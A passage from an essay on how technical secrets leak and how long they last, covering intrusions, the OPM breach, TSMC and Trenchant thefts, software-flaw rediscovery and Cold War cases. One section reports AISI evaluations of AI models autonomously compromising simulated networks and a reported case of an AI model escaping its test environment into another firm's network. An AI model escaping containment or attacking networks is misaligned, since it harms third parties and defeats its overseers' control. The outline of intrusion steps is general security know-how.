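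Public proof also lets a government or company back up an accusation in ways that private knowledge does not. After WikiLeaks published the CIA's tools, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 compared them with earlier attacks on Chinese targets. It reported that most of the attackers' tools matched the published descriptions, according to Security Affairs. China may already have suspected the CIA, but now a Chinese company could accuse it publicly and cite documents that anyone could check.

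Publication also has benefits, some of them for the owner. The CIA learned that it had lost its tools only because WikiLeaks announced it, and Microsoft seems to have fixed EpMo in May 2017 because of the Shadow Brokers. A state that had quietly bought the CIA's tools could have gone on using or studying them for years. Someone deciding whether to publish a secret should therefore treat the chance that an adversary already knows it as a reason to expect less harm from that adversary. If that chance is 21 percent, there is still a 79 percent chance that publication reveals the secret to the adversary, and it also reveals the secret to everyone else.

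## How secrets leave through networks, suppliers and departing staff

An outsider can get a secret without recruiting a spy from its access list. Hackers can break into a computer that holds a copy, a supplier can learn a process from the parts it provides, and a competitor can hire an engineer who remembers how the process works. The risk of a leak therefore depends on more than the number of people on the list.

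### How an intruder reaches a secret

Hackers hired by a foreign competitor to steal the engine maker's furnace schedule would start with whichever computer is easiest to reach, because only the furnace team and a few administrators can open the file. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*: attackers exploited a flaw in a website or other internet-facing program, sent an employee a fraudulent message, misused a genuine account, or exploited a remote-access service.

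The hackers send an accounts clerk a fake invoice. Opening it installs a program that lets them return whenever her computer is on. Her account can't open the furnace schedule, so they look for credentials that can. If an administrator repaired her computer last week, his password may still be in its memory, and they can use it to log in to other machines as him. They move from one machine to the next until they find the file server, then copy the schedule out, perhaps in small pieces that look like ordinary web traffic. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, describes much the same sequence in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

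The firm has a chance to stop the theft at each step. It could require a code from the administrator's phone as well as his password, or notice that his account is logging in to forty computers at three in the morning. But it has to protect every copy of the schedule, because the hackers need only one and will go for the least protected.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each year hackers have a 1 percent chance of stealing the schedule from the firm's own server, 2 percent from an engineer's laptop, 3 percent from the company that stores the backups and 5 percent from the supplier that makes the moulds. If the four thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10.6 percent. Making the firm's own server impossible to break into would lower this only to 9.7 percent. Taking the schedule off the supplier's computers would lower it to 5.9 percent.

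### The breach of the Office of Personnel Management

In 2014 and 2015, hackers stole background investigation files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which managed investigations for most US federal agencies. The government used these files to decide whom to trust with its secrets. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, the hackers took records on 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. About 5.6 million of the records included fingerprints. The hackers also took personnel files on 4.2 million current and former federal employees.

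OPM learned of a hacker in March 2014, when a government computer security team warned it that data was leaving its network. It watched him to gather intelligence before expelling him, Krebs on Security (2016) reported. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study* says that while OPM watched, the hacker took manuals describing its systems and key users, and that in May a second hacker logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a way back into the network. OPM removed the first hacker without noticing the second, who copied out the files between July 2014 and March 2015. OPM discovered this second breach only in April 2015.

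ODNI concluded that OPM could have blocked the intruders' continued access by requiring a second proof of identity at login. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the Republican majority's staff, also called the breach preventable and found that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated warnings from the agency's inspector general. The committee had a political interest in blaming the Obama administration, but ODNI was part of that administration and also blamed poor security.

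The breach also shows why every copy of the data needs protection. The House Oversight Committee noted that the stolen personnel records were in a shared data centre run by the Interior Department, so a hacker could have taken them even if OPM had secured its own building perfectly.

The breach probably made other secrets harder to protect, even though these files contained no weapon designs. Foreign intelligence services struggle to find the few cleared people who might sell secrets. The stolen forms named millions of possible recruits, and some listed debts, drug use and mental health treatment. The fingerprints could expose an intelligence officer travelling under a false name. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, said the data would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off".

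It is hard to say how much the breach raised the chance of a leak, partly because a foreign service that used the list well would have no reason to reveal it. Most Americans caught spying had volunteered or followed a close friend into it, so a list of strangers with money problems may be less useful than it seems. Also, many of the 19.7 million applicants had left government or never held a clearance.

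### What isolating a network achieves

An organisation can keep its most valuable files on a network with no connection to the internet, often called an air-gapped network. Hackers can't email a fake invoice to anyone on it or log in from abroad. Even if they get a program onto it, the program has no easy way to send files back. This blocks at least the usual forms of the four common ways in, and is one of the most effective protections available.

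People still have to carry software and files to and from computers that are isolated from the internet. In 2008, somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed two years later that the program on it had spread undetected through both classified and unclassified systems. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, also reached machines with no internet connection, probably on a removable drive. Stuxnet was built for sabotage, so it could succeed without sending anything back. Stealing secrets from an isolated computer is harder because the stolen files also have to be carried out.

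Isolation does little to stop an insider. Manning, Snowden and Schulte all copied files from internal networks that were separate from the public internet.

The gap also has to exist in practice. In July 2026, according to Booz Allen, an AI model escaped the environment in which its developer was testing it and broke into another company's live network. The developer had evidently thought the environment was closed. Staff may also make copies elsewhere because isolation slows their work. Security updates arrive late because somebody has to bring them in by hand, so an intruder who crosses the gap may find flaws that the owner has already fixed on its other networks.

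### What AI models can now do to a network

Until recently, a long intrusion needed skilled people at every stage. AI models can now do much of the work alone, at least in tests. The best public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, gives an advanced model access and a goal, and measures how far the model gets.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from the first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

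AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to solve.

Neither network had anyone defending it. The models started with access to the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

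AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted route in. In December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

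| Simulated network | Month of report, 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

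Zero Energy was still easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally block such requests, and disabled some Windows defences that did not work in the simulation. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.

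The models' goal was also only part of a theft. They had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research network, which would give access to most of what was on it. They did not have to work out which file was valuable or copy it out unnoticed. A model might therefore do the work between the clerk's computer and the engine maker's file server for a few hundred dollars, but the hackers would still have to get in and avoid detection.

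The trend in AI models' hacking ability matters more than any one test. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested did better than even that trend predicted. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks were eight hours or longer. But eight months after a model first completed an attack on a weakly defended network, two models were reliably taking over a hardened one.

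There is less evidence about real attacks. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may come from victims becoming better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. The figure also covers every kind of attack, including many unrelated to stealing secrets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

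### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, with some advantages. The engine maker can let a model examine its source code, settings and whole network without having to hide. At $168 a run, attacking a network the size of Zero Energy every week would cost less than $9,000 a year, and the firm would find its weaknesses before an outsider did. AISI reported in May that defenders had already made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also set up Project Glasswing, an alliance with other laboratories and companies to test the model for security work, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

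Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to deal with security flaws within hours, not days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also advised them to remove internet access from systems that don't need it and take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. He acknowledged that none of this was new.

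AI therefore probably helps organisations that already maintain their systems well and hurts those that don't. A firm that fixes flaws the same day can use a model to find more of them. A firm with twenty-year-old machines that it can't update gets a longer list of problems, while attacking it gets easier. Most large organisations have some systems they can fix quickly and some they can't update. A supplier with ten employees may have nobody to run the model or act on what it finds.

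### Suppliers and reverse engineering

Besides holding copies of a secret, a supplier may have an account on the customer's network or provide software that runs there. Hackers stole OPM's files by using a contractor's account. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to network management software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded it. The White House later said the hackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, so they ignored most of the networks they could have entered. Hackers with more help from AI might not have to be so selective.

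Suppliers also have their own reasons to want a customer's secrets. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and Apple, buys equipment from the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. A toolmaker that knows exactly how its customer will process the next generation of chips can design its tools to fit that process.

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people over the theft of TSMC secrets, Fortune (2025) reported. One was Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. According to a news report carried by WOKV, the judge found that he had used his relationships with former colleagues at TSMC to obtain its secrets, which he photographed, copied and passed on. The secrets concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time.

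In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming of Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison. It gave three TSMC engineers between two and six years, and another Tokyo Electron employee a suspended ten-month sentence, Taiwan News reported. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) for supervisory failures, but suspended the fine for three years. Tokyo Electron said that no confidential data had leaked (Chen 2026, *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*). The company may have meant that the material went no further than its own staff.

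A departing employee made the theft from TSMC possible, a supplier received the material, and employees with authorised access took some of it. TSMC could not have prevented the theft just by giving fewer people access, because the engineers who helped Chen Li-ming presumably needed the material for their work. It could have made photographing screens harder, or limited how much of the process any one engineer saw.

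Reverse engineering does not require an insider. It works on software as well as on turbine blades, so software makers lose some secrets every time they ship an update. When a company fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work out how to attack customers who have not updated. AISI includes reverse engineering in its tests, so the rapid improvement it measured probably applies here too. If models can do this work in minutes, attacks can begin very soon after a fix is published, which is one reason for NCSC's advice to act within hours.

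### Staff who change employer

An engineer who leaves a firm takes her memory with her, and no exit search can prevent that. The law usually lets her use her general skill and experience in her next job, but not her old employer's trade secrets. The two are hard to separate. If she knows that a certain cooling rate cracks blades, she will avoid it at her new firm whether or not she means to use a secret.

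Copying files is much easier to prove. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber bought in 2016. Waymo, the Google sister company that had taken over the project, sued Uber, which settled in 2018 by giving Waymo a stake in Uber worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in 2021.

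A lawsuit like Waymo's can compensate a firm for much of what it lost, and may be enough when the rival has assets in a country with effective courts. It is nearly useless if the secret has gone to a foreign intelligence service or to a firm whose government protects it.

### An executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams stole technical secrets while he was general manager of Trenchant, the unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he used his access to the firm's secure network between about 2022 and 2025 to take at least eight exploit components. He sold them to a Russian broker who advertises the Russian government as a customer.

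He signed contracts with the broker that included extra payments for continued support. He received up to $4 million in cryptocurrency for the components and admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors said the tools would have let Russia get into millions of devices. They have not said publicly which products the exploits attacked, Lawfare noted, so outsiders can't check the claim.

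Vetting did not catch Williams, the general manager of the exploit firm Trenchant. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, which must have cleared him. A short access list would not have kept him out either, since a general manager would be on almost any list the firm drew up. Trenchant might have stopped him by requiring a second person to approve each copy, a control the House Intelligence Committee recommended after Snowden's leaks.

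### Whether governments or firms keep secrets better

Governments have stronger tools for protecting secrets, since they can vet people and imprison those who leak, while firms mostly have to sue. But governments prosecuted Williams and Chen Li-ming for stealing from firms.

| Person | Whose secrets | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | US government | 35 years, commuted after about 7 |
| Jack Teixeira | US government | 15 years |
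| Chen Li-ming | TSMC | 10 years |
| Peter Williams | L3Harris Trenchant | 7 years 3 months |

These cases are too few, and the laws too different, to support a precise comparison. Still, a firm whose secrets matter to the state can be protected by nearly as much deterrence as a government agency. Taiwan convicted Chen Li-ming under both its National Security Act and its Trade Secrets Act, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak* (2026). A firm with ordinary commercial secrets, such as how to make a better ball bearing, could not expect the same help.

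Firms have an advantage over governments because they usually hold fewer secrets. The engine maker knows that its casting process matters most and can protect it above everything else. A government that classifies millions of documents has more trouble telling its staff which ones deserve the most care. Firms can also dismiss an employee they are worried about faster than most agencies.

But a firm has little reason to spend more on protecting a secret than it would lose if the secret got out. Trenchant's $35 million loss did not include the harm that the judge said Williams had done to the American and Australian intelligence services. A firm also loses money when security slows its engineers, because a competitor may get to market first. Governments can ignore much of this pressure, but they can underspend on security too, as OPM's neglect shows.

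Governments and firms also overlap, because many of the government's most valuable technical secrets are on contractors' computers. A government compartment with a small access list is probably safer from insiders than a typical firm's trade secret, but there is much less reason to think that the average agency runs its ordinary networks better than a large technology company does. Nobody can tell which side protects secrets better by counting losses, because firms can hide many thefts from the public and neither side learns of all of them.

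### Whether a hundred people is too many

In a 2019 online discussion of this comparison, one participant argued that a group of more than 100 people probably can't keep digital information secret, however hard it tries. He thought attacking computers was far easier than defending them. An exploit for a common operating system cost about $1 million, so he estimated that an attacker could get into any particular machine for less than $10 million. The attacker's main difficulty would be knowing what to look for and where.

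The price estimate looks reasonable, or perhaps too high. Williams sold eight components for up to $4 million, or up to about $500,000 each, although each may be only part of a working exploit. The AISI tests suggest that the work after entry is becoming cheap as well. A foreign state that knew exactly which file it wanted would have a good chance of getting it from an ordinary company network connected to the internet.

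The figure of 100 has much less support. Leaks by insiders can't explain it, because at the rates of disclosure estimated earlier, 100 people have at most about a 0.4 percent chance of leaking a secret in ten years. The claim must therefore rest on hacking, and the risk of hacking rises gradually with the number of people and computers. The inputs to the table are also invented. It assumes that hackers have a 1 percent chance each year of taking over any one person's computer, and shows the chance that they steal the secret within ten years if 5 percent of those takeovers lead to it, and if better internal security cuts that to 0.5 percent.

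| People with a computer on the network | 5% of takeovers reach the secret | 0.5% of takeovers reach the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

With these numbers, a careful organisation of 1,000 has the same risk as a careless one of 100. There is no threshold at 100 people. A firm of 20 that keeps its designs on a badly secured server could easily be at greater risk than a weapons programme of 2,000 on an isolated network.

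The amount stolen varies widely among the known cases. Some large organisations lost whole archives, but the CIA's better-protected Gold folder apparently wasn't taken with the material around it, and Buckeye seems to have had only a few of the NSA's tools. The rest may have been stolen undetected, but these cases make it unreasonable to assume that an intruder who gets into a large organisation gets everything.

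## How long technical secrets last

In 1970, scientists advising the US Defense Department guessed that a well-guarded secret lasts about five years. Researchers have since measured how soon firms learn about each other's products and how often two people find the same software flaw. Many of the secrets they studied were short-lived, but lifespans varied widely even among secrets of the same kind.

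### The 1970 Task Force on Secrecy

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts, set up its Task Force on Secrecy late in 1969. FAS's *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* praises its chairman, the physicist Frederick Seitz, as an early critic of government secrecy. The eight other members included Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and Marshall Rosenbluth, a physicist who also worked on it. They had worked under secrecy rules themselves, and as scientists they had a reason to want fewer of them.

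The task force's report, Defense Science Board (1970), gives two estimates of how long secrets last, with no data for either. Asked directly, the members guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and they advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year for vital information. In the summary they were more pessimistic, writing that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and that it was more reasonable to assume others would know it in as little as one.

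An average life of five years is consistent with the advice about one year. If the chance of losing a secret stays constant over time, an average of five years means that 18 percent of secrets are lost in the first year and 63 percent within five years, while 14 percent last more than ten. A planner who can't accept an 18 percent chance of failure shouldn't rely on a secret for even a year. Vital information probably has a shorter life than average because it attracts spies like Cairncross.

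The task force was pessimistic partly because it thought a determined adversary could usually get through an open society's secrecy, as the Soviet Union had done with the wartime atomic bomb project. It thought secrecy worked much better against friendly countries and incompetent enemies, who were not serious threats. It also noted that officials and journalists often disclosed classified information, and that a reasonably sophisticated group could rediscover some technical information once it decided the work was worthwhile. Its example was the hydrogen bomb, which it said Britain and China had developed without long delays despite American and Soviet secrecy. The example fits Britain better than China, because the United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, Britain succeeded in 1957 and China in 1967.

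The task force also thought that nobody had ever kept the truly important discoveries secret, such as the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work.

In 1970 the Defense Science Board Task Force on Secrecy advised the US government to leave research and most early development unclassified and to concentrate on protecting detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. An engine maker, for example, would publish its research on how alloys crystallise but keep its furnace schedules secret. The task force wanted to cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent and enforce the rules on the rest more strictly. It argued that secrecy slows technical progress in the country that imposes it, and pointed out that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. The lead might have grown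 anyway, since the United States came out of the war with far more money for research than any other country.

They also wanted every document to carry a declassification date, generally one to five years away. At the time, much Top Secret technical information stayed classified for 12 years. President Carter generally limited classification to six years in 1978, and President Reagan dropped that limit in 1982. An earlier system of automatic dates had disappointed officials because, as FAS recounts, programme managers exempted their material when they lacked staff who could judge what still needed protection.

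The five-year guess is hard to reconcile with the known rates of insider leaks. If insiders were the only risk, a secret known to N people, each with a yearly chance p of disclosing it, would last 1/(Np) years on average. At Grimes's rate of about 4 in a million, a secret known to 500 people would last about 490 years on average, and it would take about 49,000 people to bring the average down to five years. Even at the polygraph expert's maximum of 60 in a million, it would take about 3,300. Few tightly controlled secrets are known to that many people. Either insiders leak far more than anyone has counted, or most secrets are lost in other ways, such as independent discovery.

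Careless talk may account for some of the difference. FAS suspects that conversations between project workers in insecure places are a major source of losses, and counts of convicted spies don't include these leaks. Doubling the number of people who know a secret roughly doubles the chance of a deliberate disclosure, but FAS estimates that it makes an overheard disclosure four times as likely, because a larger project has many more pairs of people who talk to each other.

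### How soon rival firms find out

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American companies on how fast technology leaks between firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally had detailed information about the product or process itself, including how it worked, within about a year.

If a product takes three years to develop, its maker's rivals will therefore usually know about it by the halfway point. That is sooner than the task force's five years, which is unsurprising given how much information firms lose through suppliers and departing staff. But the data depend on what firms knew or believed about each other, and a firm can be wrong about when a rival learned something. The averages also don't show how long firms can keep their best-guarded processes secret.

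Learning about a technology is much quicker than building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, used citations to trace how ideas spread between American firms. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The scientific papers were public, so these delays have little to do with secrecy. A firm that learns of a rival's process within a year may need several more years to build on it.

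### How often two people find the same software flaw

Software flaws provide the best data on independent discovery, because companies keep dated records of who reported each one. A flaw known to a hacker but not to the software's maker is a technical secret, and it loses most of its value once the maker publishes a fix and users install it.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 flaws in four programs, nearly all rated high or critical in severity by the programs' makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when at least two separate parties reported it.

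| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, a web browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, a web browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, a phone operating system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. The Chrome records had included repeated reports from Google's automated testing system and from people who had reported the same flaw twice, and the researchers then removed these duplicates.

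The true rates are probably higher than those in the table. People stop reporting a flaw once the maker has published a fix, so the records cover only the time between the first report and the fix. They also leave out criminals and intelligence services, who don't want to report what they find. OpenSSL's records are especially poor. In 2014, two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one of them.

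*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a second study, from RAND, used private data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before they became public. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13 percent in the first year, so these figures depend heavily on how the researchers calculated them.

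Herr and colleagues thought RAND's rate was too low, noting that it rested on only about 127 flaws with usable dates and that outsiders couldn't check the data. But the two studies also covered different flaws. Herr's team used flaws of every kind that people had reported to software makers, while RAND used flaws that a private group had kept because they were useful for breaking into computers, and these may be harder to find. Herr and colleagues originally applied their own rate to the NSA's stock of flaws, but removed that passage because nobody outside government knows how the NSA's flaws differ from the rest.

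Neither study measured how often two intelligence services find the same flaw and both keep it secret. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, critics of government stockpiling most want to know this rate, and RAND measured only how often flaws become public.

The rates at which software flaws are rediscovered probably don't apply to other technical secrets. Thousands of people search Chrome for flaws, and Google pays them for what they find. An engine maker may have only three competitors that could cast a similar blade, and each can run only a limited number of experiments. Its casting process might stay secret for decades if no competitor tries the same approach, but the secret could be lost quickly if all three start working on the same alloy. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, possibly because researchers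 follow each other's work and start looking in the same places.

### The secrets that nobody can count

Hagen's objection to Grimes also applies to estimates of how long secrets last. Outsiders can list only the secrets that have come out, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

Suppose an agency created 100 secrets ten years ago. It has lost 40 of them, after four years on average, and the other 60 are still secret. A historian who sees only the 40 would conclude that secrets last four years. The agency can get a better estimate by adding up how long it has kept each secret, including the 60 it still holds, and dividing by the number lost. The 40 lasted 160 years and the 60 have lasted 600, so the estimate is 760 ÷ 40, or 19 years. This assumes that the chance of loss stays the same over time.

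The agency's figure could still be too high if others had obtained some secrets without its knowledge. If a foreign service had secretly obtained 20 of the 60 apparently safe secrets, also after four years on average, there would be 640 total years of secrecy and 60 losses, giving an average life of about 11 years. The same 100 secrets could therefore appear to last 4, 11 or 19 years, depending on which secrets and losses the observer knows about.

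Ablon and Bogart could study secrets that had not come out, because the owner of the exploits gave them its list and more than half of the flaws on it were still unknown to the public. They could not tell how many of those flaws were still secret, since someone else may have found them and said nothing. Governments could use their own records to estimate how long their secrets last in the same way, but none has published such an estimate. The task force's members had seen many classified programmes, so they probably knew of some secrets that had survived, but they would have remembered the spectacular losses best.

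### Whether secrets now last less long

Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argued that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years are now much more likely to leak. Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, served on the group that President Obama asked to review surveillance after Snowden's leaks. In a preview of the same title on Just Security, he gave his reasons and asked readers to consider what would follow if important secrets came out within months or a few years.

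Two of the three reasons Swire gave for secrets lasting less time are cheap computing and the culture of the technical staff agencies need. With cheap computing, a leaker no longer needs a newspaper to publish a document, and people can piece together secrets from scattered clues, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites. As for technical staff, contractors change jobs often, and some have listed the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn. Nobody Swire met in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 percent of its employees would. That figure is one person's guess, though a large gap between the two groups is believable.

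The third cause is that spying has changed. During the Cold War, agencies mostly listened from outside the Soviet bloc, often in ways the target could not detect. Now they break into computers, and the target may detect them. They also attack the same phones and programs that their own citizens use, which gives insiders a reason to tell the public.

Swire was writing about intelligence operations, and only part of his argument applies to technical secrets. His point about detection applies, since Chinese hackers probably got at least some of the NSA's tools by watching the NSA use them. His point about conscience applies much less, because an engineer might leak a document out of opposition to mass surveillance, but few people would feel a moral duty to publish a technical secret such as a furnace schedule.

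Swire also gave no figure for either period's half-life, the time in which half of a group of secrets is lost. His main example was the theft of the OPM files, and the mass disclosures since 2010 also fit his case, but a list of leaks can't show how many secrets survived. He noted that Cold War spies passed secrets to the other side without the public finding out. Some of the apparent decline in half-life could therefore come from people leaking publicly what they would once have sold to one government. Owners would then learn of more losses, even if adversaries learned no more than before.

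Schneier (2015), in a post also called *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, passed on Swire's argument, and his readers disputed it in the comments. One called the decline temporary, because those who keep secrets and those who expose them each take a while to respond to the other. Another replied that moving files from paper to networks had made secrets permanently harder to keep. Anonymous comments carry little weight, but there is evidence for both views. The Defense Department restricted removable media after Manning's leak, which fits the first view, but Snowden still got his files out, which fits the second.

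### What data would show a decline

To show that secrets don't last as long as they used to, an agency would need to compare secrets created in different years at the same age. It could pick 500 secrets at random from 1990 and 500 from 2010, and count how many from each group it had lost after ten years. It would also have to record how each loss happened and how many people had access, because a network open to more people would lose more secrets even if nothing else had changed.

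Simple comparisons of leaks can mislead. If an agency created 1,000 secrets in one decade and lost 50, then created 10,000 in another and lost 500, leaks would rise tenfold while the chance of losing any one secret stayed at 5 percent. Comparing the ages of leaked documents can also mislead, because any secret from 2020 that has already leaked must have lasted less than seven years, so recent losses always look quick. When one insider copies a whole archive, the losses should not count as thousands of separate failures, although each lost document matters to whoever relied on it.

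The closest public data are Herbig's counts of spies, which fell after the 1980s. These counts omit hacking, where Swire's argument is strongest. An agency that counted hacking too would find more thefts as its monitoring improved, and would have to avoid mistaking this for an increase in theft.

### Secrets that lasted for decades

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and did not say so publicly until December 1997. Until then, outsiders who tried to count long-lived secrets would have missed it.

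In the early 1970s, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly developed public-key cryptography. Older ciphers required two people to share a secret key before they could communicate safely. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. American academics discovered the same ideas independently within a few years, and websites now rely on them to protect payments.

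| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can communicate secretly without first sharing a key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical method that uses large prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way for two people to agree on a key in the open | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

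GCHQ kept secret for 27 years that it had been first. Others found the methods themselves after two to six years, which is close to the task force's guess. Mathematicians could rediscover the methods, but they could not have worked out from mathematics what Ellis wrote in 1970. The case is therefore weak evidence that a government can keep a useful technique from a capable rival for decades.

Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of slightly different messages, stayed out of public view for about 16 years. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while they were designing a cipher that became an American government standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. They kept quiet about the technique after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in about 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his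 colleagues had already known of it. It perhaps stayed secret so long because few people outside governments were working on ciphers for much of that time. Soviet cryptographers may have known of it too.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, said in 1948 that the argument that no secret can last long "flies in the face of the facts", according to FAS. His example was the pulse detection of submarines, which the United States had spent years developing and had kept secret, to its great benefit in the war. Other experts have thought that how long secrets last depends too much on the technology for any general figure. FAS reports an estimate that some conventional weapon technologies become obsolete in about five years, while the government has kept some nuclear weapons data classified for more than 40 years.

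Those 40 years are how long the government kept the markings on the documents. An adversary may have known the contents for much of that time. Some of the data may have stayed secret throughout, but the markings would look the same in either case.

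## What a thief still needs in order to use a stolen secret

A country that steals a technical secret may still need years to use it. In June 1945, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch and measurements of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. In between, it had to find uranium, build reactors and teach people skills they could not learn from the stolen papers.

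### How the Manhattan Project guarded the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which the United States ran with British and Canadian help, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Staff turnover was high, so perhaps half a million worked on it at some point. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, strictly limited what workers were told to what their jobs required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium, without knowing what the machines did. Officials also used code names, opened letters and listened to telephone calls.

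The compartments were looser at Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, persuaded Groves that scientists working on one part of the bomb needed to hear about the others, and he held regular meetings where they could. This probably sped up the work, but it also allowed a spy on the scientific staff to learn about most of the design.

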